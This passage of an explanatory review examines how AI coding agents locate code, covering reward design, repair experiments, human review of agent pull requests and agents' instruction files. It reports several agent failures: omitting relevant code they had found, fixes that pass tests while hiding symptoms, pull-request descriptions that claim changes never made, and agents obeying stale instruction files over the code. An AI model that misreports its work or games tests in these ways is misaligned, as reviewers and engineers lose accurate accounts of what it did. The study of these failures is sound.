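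Agreement between runs may be somewhat more useful for location claims than for GPQA questions. A GPQA question has four options, so two runs can easily agree by chance or because both are biased towards the same position in the list. Agreement was a better guide on AIME, a mathematics competition where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A codebase also has thousands of possible locations, but runs can still agree on a wrong one, such as a prominent function like `request_reset`.

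Using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives the example of two older models, one from Google and one from the company Writer. When both were wrong on a set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although they have no publicly stated connection.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so voting discarded many correct answers that only a minority gave.

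Discarding minority answers would be especially harmful for omissions. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of finding the gateway's limit, independently of the others. Over five runs:

- the chance that at least one run finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%
- the chance that at least three runs find it is about 6%

An engineer who keeps only the places named in a majority of runs will almost always miss the gateway. Opening every place named in any run is better. This is practical because an engineer can read `gateway.yaml` in a minute, whereas an examinee with conflicting answers to a science question may have no quick way to settle the matter.

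The 67% figure assumes the runs are independent. If the model never searches configuration files, the chance of finding the gateway is close to zero however many times someone asks. Telling the second model what the first one found, and asking what else could stop a reset email, should make it less likely to repeat the same search.

### Training agents to match a gold set

Developers can also build a check into training. Reinforcement learning can use a score that a program calculates, called a reward, instead of human ratings. For a search agent, the program can compare the locations the agent lists with the places an accepted fix changed.

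The reward in *CodeScout* is the sum of three F1 scores, for files, modules (mostly classes) and functions. The researchers applied it to small models from the Qwen3 family. For the largest, with 14 billion parameters, the main effect on file names was to remove wrong ones:

| Benchmark | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 31% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
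| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 28% | 69% | 48% | 49% |

Training more than doubled precision on two of the benchmarks and nearly doubled it on the third, but the larger model missed about as many correct files as before. Its recall for functions rose from 24% to 40% on SWE-bench Verified, and a smaller model's file recall also improved. After training, the larger model still missed about half of the correct files on SWE-bench Pro.

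*CodeScout* argues that precision matters more than recall when another agent will use the list to write a fix. Irrelevant code distracts that agent, but it can usually find whatever is missing with a few more searches. The argument is weaker for a newcomer who asks where a limit is, because they can dismiss an irrelevant file by opening it but may never search for a missing one.

The reward can also penalise a correct answer. *CodeScout* removes files that aren't written in Python from its gold sets. If the accepted fix changed `accounts/reset.py`, an agent that named only that file would have a file F1 of 1. If it also named `deploy/gateway.yaml`, its precision would fall to 50% and its F1 would be

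2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The agent would lose a third of a point for finding the second limit. With enough examples like this, it could learn to leave configuration files out.

Developers can give recall more weight. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* compares F1 with F2, which counts recall more heavily:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on F2 instead of F1 raised file recall from 73% to 76% on SWE-bench Lite and from 53% to 59% on a benchmark in seven other programming languages. Precision fell from 65% to 47% on the first and from 67% to 50% on the second, which is a large loss if someone has to read all the extra files. Using F2 also doesn't solve the problem with the gateway, because changing the weights of precision and recall can't make up for a correct place missing from the gold set. The answer that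 names both files would have an F2 of 0.83, which is still below the score for naming one.

Training can discourage the searches that a completeness claim needs. Before reinforcement learning, the same researchers trained their models to imitate a stronger model's searches, giving a weight of 1 to steps that found a new gold file and 0.05 to steps that returned nothing. These weights suit teaching a model to find files quickly, but searches that return nothing are most of the evidence for "nowhere else". In one version of the later training, the reward also fell by 1% for each turn after the second, up to 8%. The agent learned to finish in about three turns, with roughly two searches. Its F1 score hardly changed, so the extra searching had been of little use for matching the gold set. The reward doesn't measure whether that searching would have found relevant code outside the set.

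Agents also leave out places they have already seen. *A2Agent* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that used the same 8-billion-parameter model. In over 40% of each existing method's failures, the agent had found a correct location but left it out of its answer. The researchers added a reward for reporting a larger share of the correct locations the agent had found. This substantially reduced the omissions, and removing that part of the reward lowered the F1 score for files by 1.6 percentage points.

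The finding suggests another quick check. An engineer can list the files an agent opened but didn't name. If the agent had opened `gateway.yaml` and dismissed it, the file would be on that list. The list could be long for an agent that reads widely, and larger models may make this mistake less often. The new reward has a similar limit, because it ignores gold locations the agent never came across and correct locations that aren't in the gold set.

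All of these rewards score a list of locations. They don't test whether the agent's description of a function is true, whether the code runs in production, or whether a claim of "nowhere else" is justified. They also give the agent no reason to report that a feature doesn't exist, because every training issue has at least one correct location and an empty answer gets no reward. If someone asks such an agent where a program limits reset emails, and the program has no limit, the agent may well give a plausible location.

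## Experiments on what a wrong location does to the resulting change

Researchers have studied how a wrong location affects the resulting code change by giving coding agents different location information and running tests on their repairs. How much a wrong location harms the repair depends largely on whether the agent can look beyond the suggested places.

### Agents that can search gain little from true locations

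Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, had agents using three different models attempt the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified under four conditions. The agents got no suggested locations, files predicted by one of two smaller models, or the files that the accepted fix changed. The suggestions were starting points, and the agents could still search the whole repository. The agents resolved 44.7% of issues without suggestions, 48.9% and 49.1% with the two sets of predicted files, and 52.4% with the true files.

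Giving models the right files raised success by 7.7 percentage points. Of the 830 attempts that failed without suggestions, 230 succeeded with the true files, but another 114 went from success to failure, leaving a net gain of 116 attempts, or about one in seven of the original failures. Each model tried each issue only once per condition, so much of this switching was probably due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from saving time, because attempts had a 30-minute limit and the true files shortened them by about two and a half minutes on average.

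A stronger model gained less. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same issues, also with a version of mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | No locations | True files | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4% | 46.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 49.8% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 53.4% | 60.8% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna opened at least one of the right files in 99% of runs without help, which left little room for improvement. Naming the functions or classes as well raised its success rate to 76.2%.

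Locations helped more when the issue gave fewer clues. Shi and colleagues had a model remove direct hints about where the code was from the issues. Success without locations then fell to 68.4%, and providing the true files raised it by 4.0 points. A newcomer's question is probably closer to these rewritten issues than to the originals.

On the original issues, describing the bug's cause helped more than giving the bug's location, raising success to 77.8%. This resembles Alaboudi and LaToza's finding that explanations helped developers more than locations did. But a model wrote the descriptions after seeing the accepted fix, so they may have included part of the solution. They also helped no more than locations did on 221 larger bugs from SWE-bench Pro. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) reports that a test reproducing the problem helped agents more than the location of the fix did on all three benchmarks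 it used.

### What wrong suggestions do

Shi and colleagues also tested suggestions from six real bug-locating tools, on SWE-bench Verified and on 854 Java bugs. The success rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of tool and model, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.40 points in the other. None of the losses was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results conflict with *Loc2Repair*, which found a gain from predicted files. The agents in the newer study may have needed less help, since they usually found a correct file by themselves.

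When a tool's list contained no correct location, the success rate fell in 16 of the 18 combinations. The average loss, calculated from the published results, was about 4 percentage points. The largest drop was from 60.4% to 48.1%, for GPT-5.6 Luna with the tool OrcaLoca.

Agents often recovered from wrong file suggestions. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where every suggested file was wrong and the agent opened one of them first. GPT-5.6 Luna later reached a correct file in 67% to 91% of these cases, depending on the tool, and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 35% to 67%. Some agents followed function calls out of the suggested file, and others found evidence against the suggested explanation.

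Wrong line numbers can also be worse than none. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), three models repaired an average of 54.3 security flaws when given exact line numbers, 46.3 when given none and 42.7 when given imprecise ones.

### When the agent sees only the claimed code

In a separate test on 150 issues from *SWE-Explore*, Zhang and colleagues prevented the repairing agent from searching any further. They hid every file that the claim didn't mention and blanked out the unclaimed lines in the rest, which kept the line numbers unchanged. The agent then tried to write a fix from what remained. The results are averages for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro:

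| Source of the visible code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Gold set | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 48.0% |
| Text ranking (TF-IDF) | 26.0% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

The agent resolved about a fifth fewer issues with Claude Code's regions than with the gold set. With CoSIL's regions, it resolved almost as many as with the gold set despite their high noise rate, probably because CoSIL returned whole files and so left out much less of the needed code.

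Other experiments without search show a similarly large effect. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave GPT-5-mini selected code and no search tools. GPT-5-mini resolved 3.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with no files, 56.2% with the files that needed to change, and 60.6% with those files plus related ones chosen by a model. The best combination of files, functions and marked lines reached 63.4%. The model that chose the related files had seen the correct locations, so a real search would probably find less useful files.

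The effect of a wrong location also depends on how much of the file the agent can see. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) observes that a model with the whole file can still find the bug if the suggested function is wrong, while a model that may rewrite only one function depends entirely on that function being the right one. An engineer who reads only `check_reset_quota` would likewise miss a bug in another function.

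### Missing code did more harm than extra code

Zhang and colleagues then tested missing and irrelevant code separately. They showed the agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the regions in the gold set, and either left out the rest or replaced it with random code from elsewhere in the project. On easier issues, success stayed low up to 50% and jumped between 50% and 75%. The random code lowered success by 7 to 9 percentage points when none of the needed code was visible, but made little difference once at least 75% was visible.

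A jump like this is what one would expect if a fix depends on several pieces of code at once. Suppose an issue has four relevant regions and the agent can't write the fix without two of them. If it sees a random selection, the chance that both are visible is:

- 1/6 with two regions (50%)
- 1/2 with three regions (75%)
- 1 with all four

On harder issues, the amount of visible code mattered much less, probably because the models often couldn't write the fix even with everything they needed. On easier issues, the models succeeded slightly less often with a quarter of the needed code than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models given no code relied on what they had memorized about these public projects, and that a fragment of the real code interfered with this.

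Omissions therefore did more harm than false locations in this setting, but the experiment's design favours that result. The agent could not search for missing code, which made omissions as harmful as possible. The extra code was random, so it was probably easy to dismiss. The tools that Shi and colleagues tested made mistakes that were more plausible, and those did some harm even though the agent could search.

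The effects are different again for a person. An engineer can search for missing code, but probably won't unless they suspect something is missing. A person also takes longer to dismiss a false location, roughly a minute each in the experiment by Xia and colleagues. If an omission wastes an hour, an assistant could add up to 60 false locations for each omission it prevents before the engineer loses time overall. People would lose patience long before that, as many participants did. A few doubtful locations are probably worth including in an answer, but dozens are not.

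### Agents find the right code and leave it out

An agent can find relevant code and still leave it out of its answer. *ContextBench* compares the relevant ("gold") code that an agent viewed with the code the agent listed as essential. GPT-5 left out 18% of the gold code it had viewed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 each left out more than 40%. The researchers describe the omitted code as unused, but an agent could have learned something from it. The list matters more for a location claim, because the reader sees only the list.

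In one case, Django was ignoring a time-zone setting for databases. OpenHands searched for a function that only the MySQL code uses and fixed only the MySQL code. It had seen folders for two other databases, SQLite and Oracle, in a directory listing but never looked in them, even though it had reproduced the bug in SQLite. An engineer who asked where the bug was and heard only about MySQL would have received an incomplete answer, much like the one in the password-reset example.

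*SHERLOC* (2026) examines 55 issues where a bug-locating tool's first choice missed the right files completely. In 22 (40%), the tool had explored the correct area, often opening the right file, and then chose another. In 15 more, it chose a wrong file in the right directory. Checking the files an agent opened but didn't name could therefore catch some wrong answers as well as omissions.

### How many failed repairs are in the wrong place

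Several groups have sorted failed repairs by cause. At the low end, they attribute under 1% of failures to location errors; at the high end, location errors are the most common cause. The results differ mostly because the groups studied different tasks and defined location errors differently.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) classified 1,100 failed runs by three small open models in six kinds of agent software. In 129 runs (11.7%), the submitted change touched none of the files in the accepted fix. The share was 6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 9% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 19% for Devstral Small.

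The 11.7% probably understates the problem. If an agent got stuck or ran out of budget, the run went into another group, even if the agent had been looking in the wrong place. Among the 632 failures in which the agent completed a repair, 20% were location errors. A change to the wrong function in the right file didn't count as a location error either. Two Claude models sorted the runs and initially agreed on only 71% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain.

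*SWE-Next* (2026) attributes 8.7% of failures to search and location errors, and 75.7% to fixes that ran but failed at least one of the target tests. The location errors are closer to omissions, because the agent changed a place that seemed relevant but addressed only part of the bug.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), only one of 263 failures happened because the agent didn't find the relevant code. Another 57 (22%) happened because the agent's code didn't reach the part of the program that users see, which is a failure of deployment in the terms used for location claims.

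Location matters more for long tasks in large systems. *LoLBench* (2026) attributes more failures to locating code than to any other phase for 19 of the 28 agents it tested. The most common problem was missing context from other modules. Software that works in fixed stages is also vulnerable to wrong locations, because later stages consider only what earlier ones selected. *BLAgent* (2026) reports that one such system went wrong on most of its unresolved issues while choosing the file, function or line.

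Finding the right place is often not enough. In *BC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot failed 176 of 505 attempts to fix bugs in business software. In 78 of those failures (44%), it edited a region that the accepted fix also changed, but made the wrong edit. A failed fix therefore doesn't prove that the assistant named the wrong place.

### Changes in the wrong place can pass the tests

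These experiments mostly judge a repair by whether it passes tests. Benchmark tests usually check the behaviour that the original developers fixed, so they catch many changes in the wrong place. An engineer handling a new complaint often has no such test, so a faulty repair that would fail a benchmark's tests could reach customers.

A change in an unexpected place can also pass the tests. Shi and colleagues read 40 runs in which every suggested location was wrong. In 23 of them the agent kept its main change in the suggested code, and nine of those changes passed the tests. Some may have been good fixes, since many bugs can be fixed in more than one way. When a model resolved the same issue in SWE-bench Verified at least twice, its fixes changed different files in 11.6% of cases. Others may have hidden a symptom that the tests checked, much as some students stopped the Tetris blocks from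 rising without correcting the faulty setting. Passing the tests doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the change.

The tests can also leave out part of the system. In the password-reset example, a benchmark whose tests ran without the gateway would record the engineer's change as a successful repair.

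## Records, interviews and surveys of AI use in real projects

When a coding agent changes a real project, someone usually decides whether to accept the change. Researchers have used records of these decisions, along with interviews and surveys, to study how much people check and what they accept. The evidence is mostly about changes to code, not answers to questions about it. But a reviewer who asks whether a change is in the right place, and whether it should also be made elsewhere, is checking a claim about where functionality lives.

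### How often people review AI-written changes

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted reviews in public AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks, even a bare approval.

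People reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was usually lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a minority who submit many pull requests. AI use often leaves no trace, so some of the pull requests without signs of it surely contained AI-written code, which makes the comparison less exact.

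Reviews were much rarer for "fleet operators", 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk with automated tools. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, the typical rate was higher, at 40%. The researchers identified these accounts by a threshold of 300 merged pull requests in a quarter, so some of them may use little AI.

By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had also fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Regular contributors who used AI were submitting about three times as much code as before. Multiplying the two figures (3.02 × 0.36 ≈ 1.1) suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as they used to, but spread them over three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different groups of pull requests.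 Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer small faults.

Other studies found different trends. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they made 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Both results could be right, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

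The comparison with human-written code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues report, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. If those developers count as independent reviewers, the review rate is higher than for human-written code, and if they don't, it is lower. For location claims, it makes sense to leave them out, because a developer who believed that `check_reset_quota` was the only limit on password-reset emails would see nothing wrong with a change to that function alone.

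### What maintainers reject and what companies undo

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether projects would accept changes that pass a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers (people who decide what goes into a project) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

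The reviewers in METR's study would have refused to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. That figure is adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

For each refusal, the maintainers chose one main reason:

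- the change didn't fix the problem or had bugs
- it broke other code
- its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards

None of these reasons is specific to location errors. A change to the wrong function might fall under the first, and a change that hides a symptom in an odd place might fall under the third. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents in ordinary use may do considerably better.

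He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

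Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid (reverted) did not rise, and neither did the rate of fixes after merging. This is good evidence that the company was not merging a growing proportion of obviously broken code. But with twice as many pull requests, the same revert rate means twice as many reverts. Most of the extra output came from newer repositories, so the result is weaker evidence about old code, where newcomers often need the most help.

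A revert rate can't measure location errors because many of them give nobody a reason to revert anything. Suppose the engineer raises the limit in `check_reset_quota`. The change matches its description and breaks nothing, so a colleague approves it. The complaints continue, and weeks later someone finds the limit in `gateway.yaml` and raises that too. The company's records now show two merged pull requests and no reverts, so the omission increased the engineers' productivity by the company's chosen measure.

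Tracing bugs back to their origin has a similar weakness. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests introduced bugs at rates comparable to, and often lower than, those of human-written ones. It used SZZ, a method that starts from a bug fix and finds the earlier change that last touched the corrected lines. This works when the mistake was writing a bad line, but if the mistake was overlooking an existing line, SZZ attributes the bug to whoever wrote that line. In the example, it would attribute the bug to the author of the gateway's limit and not the engineer who missed it.

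### Looking for a record that labels errors by cause

Calculating a rate of location errors requires labeling each error by its cause. No published record of real projects appears to do this for wrong locations, though several come close.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 unmerged pull requests written by agents. The main groups are problems with the reviewer, the pull request, the code and the agent. One label covers changes submitted to the wrong branch, but a change to the wrong function would probably count as incorrect code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines 306 rejected fixes. Of these, 17.3% were rejected because of long inactivity and another 5.9% were superseded by a different pull request, so a rejection often doesn't mean the agent was wrong.

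The closest match is *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), which labels cases where an agent's description of its change doesn't match the change. In 45.4% of these cases, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, which is similar to naming a false location. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, which is similar to omitting a location. The mix varied widely between agents. Claims of nonexistent changes made up 74% of GitHub Copilot's mismatches, while descriptions that understated the changes were Cursor's largest group, at 52.8%.

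These are shares of the mismatched descriptions, so they don't show how often agents' descriptions are wrong. The mismatches are also easier to detect than errors in location claims, because a pull request lists every line that changed. A reviewer can find every omission by comparing the description with that list, but nobody has a similar list of every place that limits password-reset emails.

A company could collect the missing figures itself by recording, whenever an issue needed a second fix, whether the first was in the wrong place, was in only one of several places that needed changing, or was simply a bad fix.

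### What developers check, skip and take on trust

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly, 12 of them daily. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents and employs the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable and most of these developers gave them fairly small tasks.

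The developers mainly checked finished work. They read the changed files, ran tests and sometimes asked another model to review the work. How carefully they did this depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. This saves time, but they also ignore the record of the agent's searches, which is the best evidence of whether it found everything.

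The researchers identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent in areas they didn't know

The last shortcut is the most worrying for location claims, since people tend to ask where something is when they don't know the code. One developer said of unfamiliar libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had released a feature in Go after less than a month of learning the language. That developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

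One developer did spot-check for important files that the agent had missed, which works only for someone who already knows which files are important. The same developer asked agents to diagram how data moves through a large change, to see whether all the main parts were there. But an agent that hasn't found the gateway will leave it out of the diagram too. The developer also gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but the tests of repeated questions showed that agreement between models is weak evidence.

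Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness. This fits the cost rule from earlier. But none of the four shortcuts is likely to reveal a place the AI missed in a codebase the developer doesn't know.

### The burden on reviewers

An independent survey suggests that reviewers have more to check than before. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen the number needing review increase, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited people by email and LinkedIn, so those with strong feelings about AI-written code may have been more likely to answer.

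The respondents did not reject a change merely because an AI had written it. They were more willing to review one if it had a limited scope, an explanation that referred to the project, and evidence beyond passing automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these are missing. For example, if a contributor doesn't list where else they looked for a limit on reset emails, the reviewer has to search from scratch instead of rerunning the contributor's searches.

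A much larger survey comes from researchers at Microsoft, who questioned developers at their own company. In Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2,590 developers answered at least the opening questions, about 9% of those invited. Among the 322 who were asked how their reviews had changed since AI began writing code:

- 71% said they now focused more on high-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed
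- 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed

This shift could make some location errors easier to catch and others harder. A reviewer who thinks about the design of the whole system is more likely to ask about the gateway, but may be less likely to notice that a change is in the wrong function.

Developers who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. This result is somewhat more credible because Microsoft sells such tools and had little commercial reason to want it. The survey can't show that the tools don't help, because developers with the heaviest workloads may be the most eager to use them.

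### What project policies require

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules about AI-assisted contributions in 1,000 popular open-source projects and found them in 118. Of these policies, 92 allow such contributions and 26 discourage them. Eighty-eight of the 118 (74%) require human oversight, and the researchers counted 60 that require contributors to disclose AI use. The count of 60 is slightly too high because it includes Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

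The terminal program Ghostty has one of the more demanding policies. Contributors must be able to explain, without help from an AI, what their changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system. The part about interactions comes closest to requiring a check of completeness. Most of the quoted policies require only that someone review, understand and take responsibility for the submitted code. An engineer could honestly meet that standard with a change to `check_reset_quota` without learning that `gateway.yaml` exists.

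The 88 policies also cover fewer than one in ten of the projects examined, and the study didn't measure whether contributors follow them.

### Location claims written down for agents

Some location claims last much longer than a conversation. Many projects have instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents load at the start of every session. These files often list the codebase's main directories and what each one holds. If an entry is wrong, every later session starts with the same mistake.

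Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 file and directory paths from the instruction files of open-source projects. A script could not find 5.3% of them. The researchers then examined 180 of the missing paths by hand and found that only 42% were real errors. Most of the others were examples, placeholders or paths outside the repository. The estimated error rate is therefore

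0.053 × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%

This is similar to their estimate of 3.5% for the same projects' README files, which introduce a project to human readers.

Slightly more than half of the real errors were paths that had been wrong from the start. Some named directories that the developers had planned but never built, and others seemed to be invented. The rest became wrong when somebody moved or deleted the code. Developers corrected or removed 61% of these outdated paths, usually in the same change that moved the code. Those they didn't fix promptly tended to remain, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

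In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Treude and Baltes found outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. This is higher than Ghimire and Damian's 2.2% at least partly because it counts repositories rather than paths. A typical project in Ghimire and Damian's data listed nine paths. If each path had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of such projects would have at least one error.

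The 2.2% covers only whether the places on the map exist. The script didn't test whether the code in a directory does what the file says it does, or whether the map leaves out other relevant places.

Claims about a whole codebase were wrong much more often. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, such as a rule against using a certain library in business code. A single exception breaks such a rule, just as it disproves a claim that functionality exists "nowhere else". At least 33 of the rules (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, compared with roughly 1.2% of paths. The library rule had 107 exceptions.

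The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of these rules describe the code developers want. One file bans a library, with a note that the team is "actively removing" it. Most files have no such note, so a newcomer could easily read "do not use this library" as evidence that nothing uses it.

### Reviews of instruction files

Tests don't normally detect a false sentence in an instruction file, so the main protection is a person who reads it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In 71.9% of them, no reviewer made a substantive comment about the instructions, and in some of these the reviewers discussed only the code. The sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share without substantive comments about the instructions is probably higher among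 all such changes.

When people and AI reviewers did comment on the instructions, they pointed out factual errors 262 times, outdated content 78 times and invented content 46 times. One file, for example, mentioned a `public` directory that the repository didn't contain.

The researchers then tested whether AI reviewers would find the problems that people had raised. Each agent received the full repository as it was at the time. Codex ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenCode on DeepSeek-v4-pro.

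| Problem raised by people | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 199 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Outdated content | 69 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented file, command or practice | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Something missing | 648 | 5 | 22 | 27 |
| All problems | 1,912 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

These percentages probably understate the agents' ability. An agent got credit only for raising the same concern as a person, and many concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was worth having. The agents may also have found real problems that the human reviewers missed. Codex often did little work, and 32% of its reviews were shorter than 600 characters.

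The result for invented content is harder to excuse, because the agents could often have checked that content by looking in the repository. OpenCode praised one file for steering agents away from an old `services/` directory that did not exist. These failures may be partly because a reviewing agent loads the instruction file as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues report that in several cases the agent obeyed the rules it was supposed to be assessing.

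A simple script is a better check for nonexistent paths than any of these reviewers. If it worked like Ghimire and Damian's, more than half of its warnings would be false alarms, but a person can dismiss most of those in seconds.

### Whether instruction files help

Coding agents can follow outdated instructions over what they see in the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects where the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for reporting progress when all the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

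The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. An instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of them. The researchers then added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code in a conflict and report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts in every run.

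The fix suits files that describe the past, the only kind in the experiment. It could backfire with the rules that Ghimire and Damian found, because many of them describe where a project is heading. An agent told to follow existing code might keep using the library that the team is trying to remove. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies would still help in both cases, because a person could then decide which source is out of date.

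The experiment tested conventions rather than locations. An agent that reads "password reset is in `accounts/reset.py`" will usually discover the mistake if the file no longer exists. If the file is still there but the website has stopped using it, the agent may well edit the wrong code. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on one complex project, describes at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing.

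Researchers also disagree about whether accurate instruction files are worth having. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that the files always increased the cost and the number of steps. Agents succeeded slightly more often with files written by developers and slightly less often with files written by language models, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the files did not work well as overviews of a repository. Ghimire and Damian cite another study in which `AGENTS.md` files reduced the agents' running time and the amount of text they produced. The effect on cost may depend on the tasks and the files.

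Errors probably don't explain why the overviews helped so little, since about 98% of the listed paths exist. More likely, the overviews added little because an agent can list the directories itself in a second. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* therefore recommends including only specific instructions that the codebase doesn't already provide. For the company in the password-reset example, a note that the gateway also limits requests would probably be more useful than a complete list of directories, as long as someone removes the note if the gateway stops limiting them.

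## Case reports of false statements about code sent to maintainers

Someone who reports a security flaw in a program makes a location claim, that a particular function at a particular line does something dangerous. The program's maintainers have to check the claim, and some projects publish both the report and the verdict. One of the fullest records comes from curl, a program and library of about 180,000 lines that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, so his team can't ignore a report that might be true.

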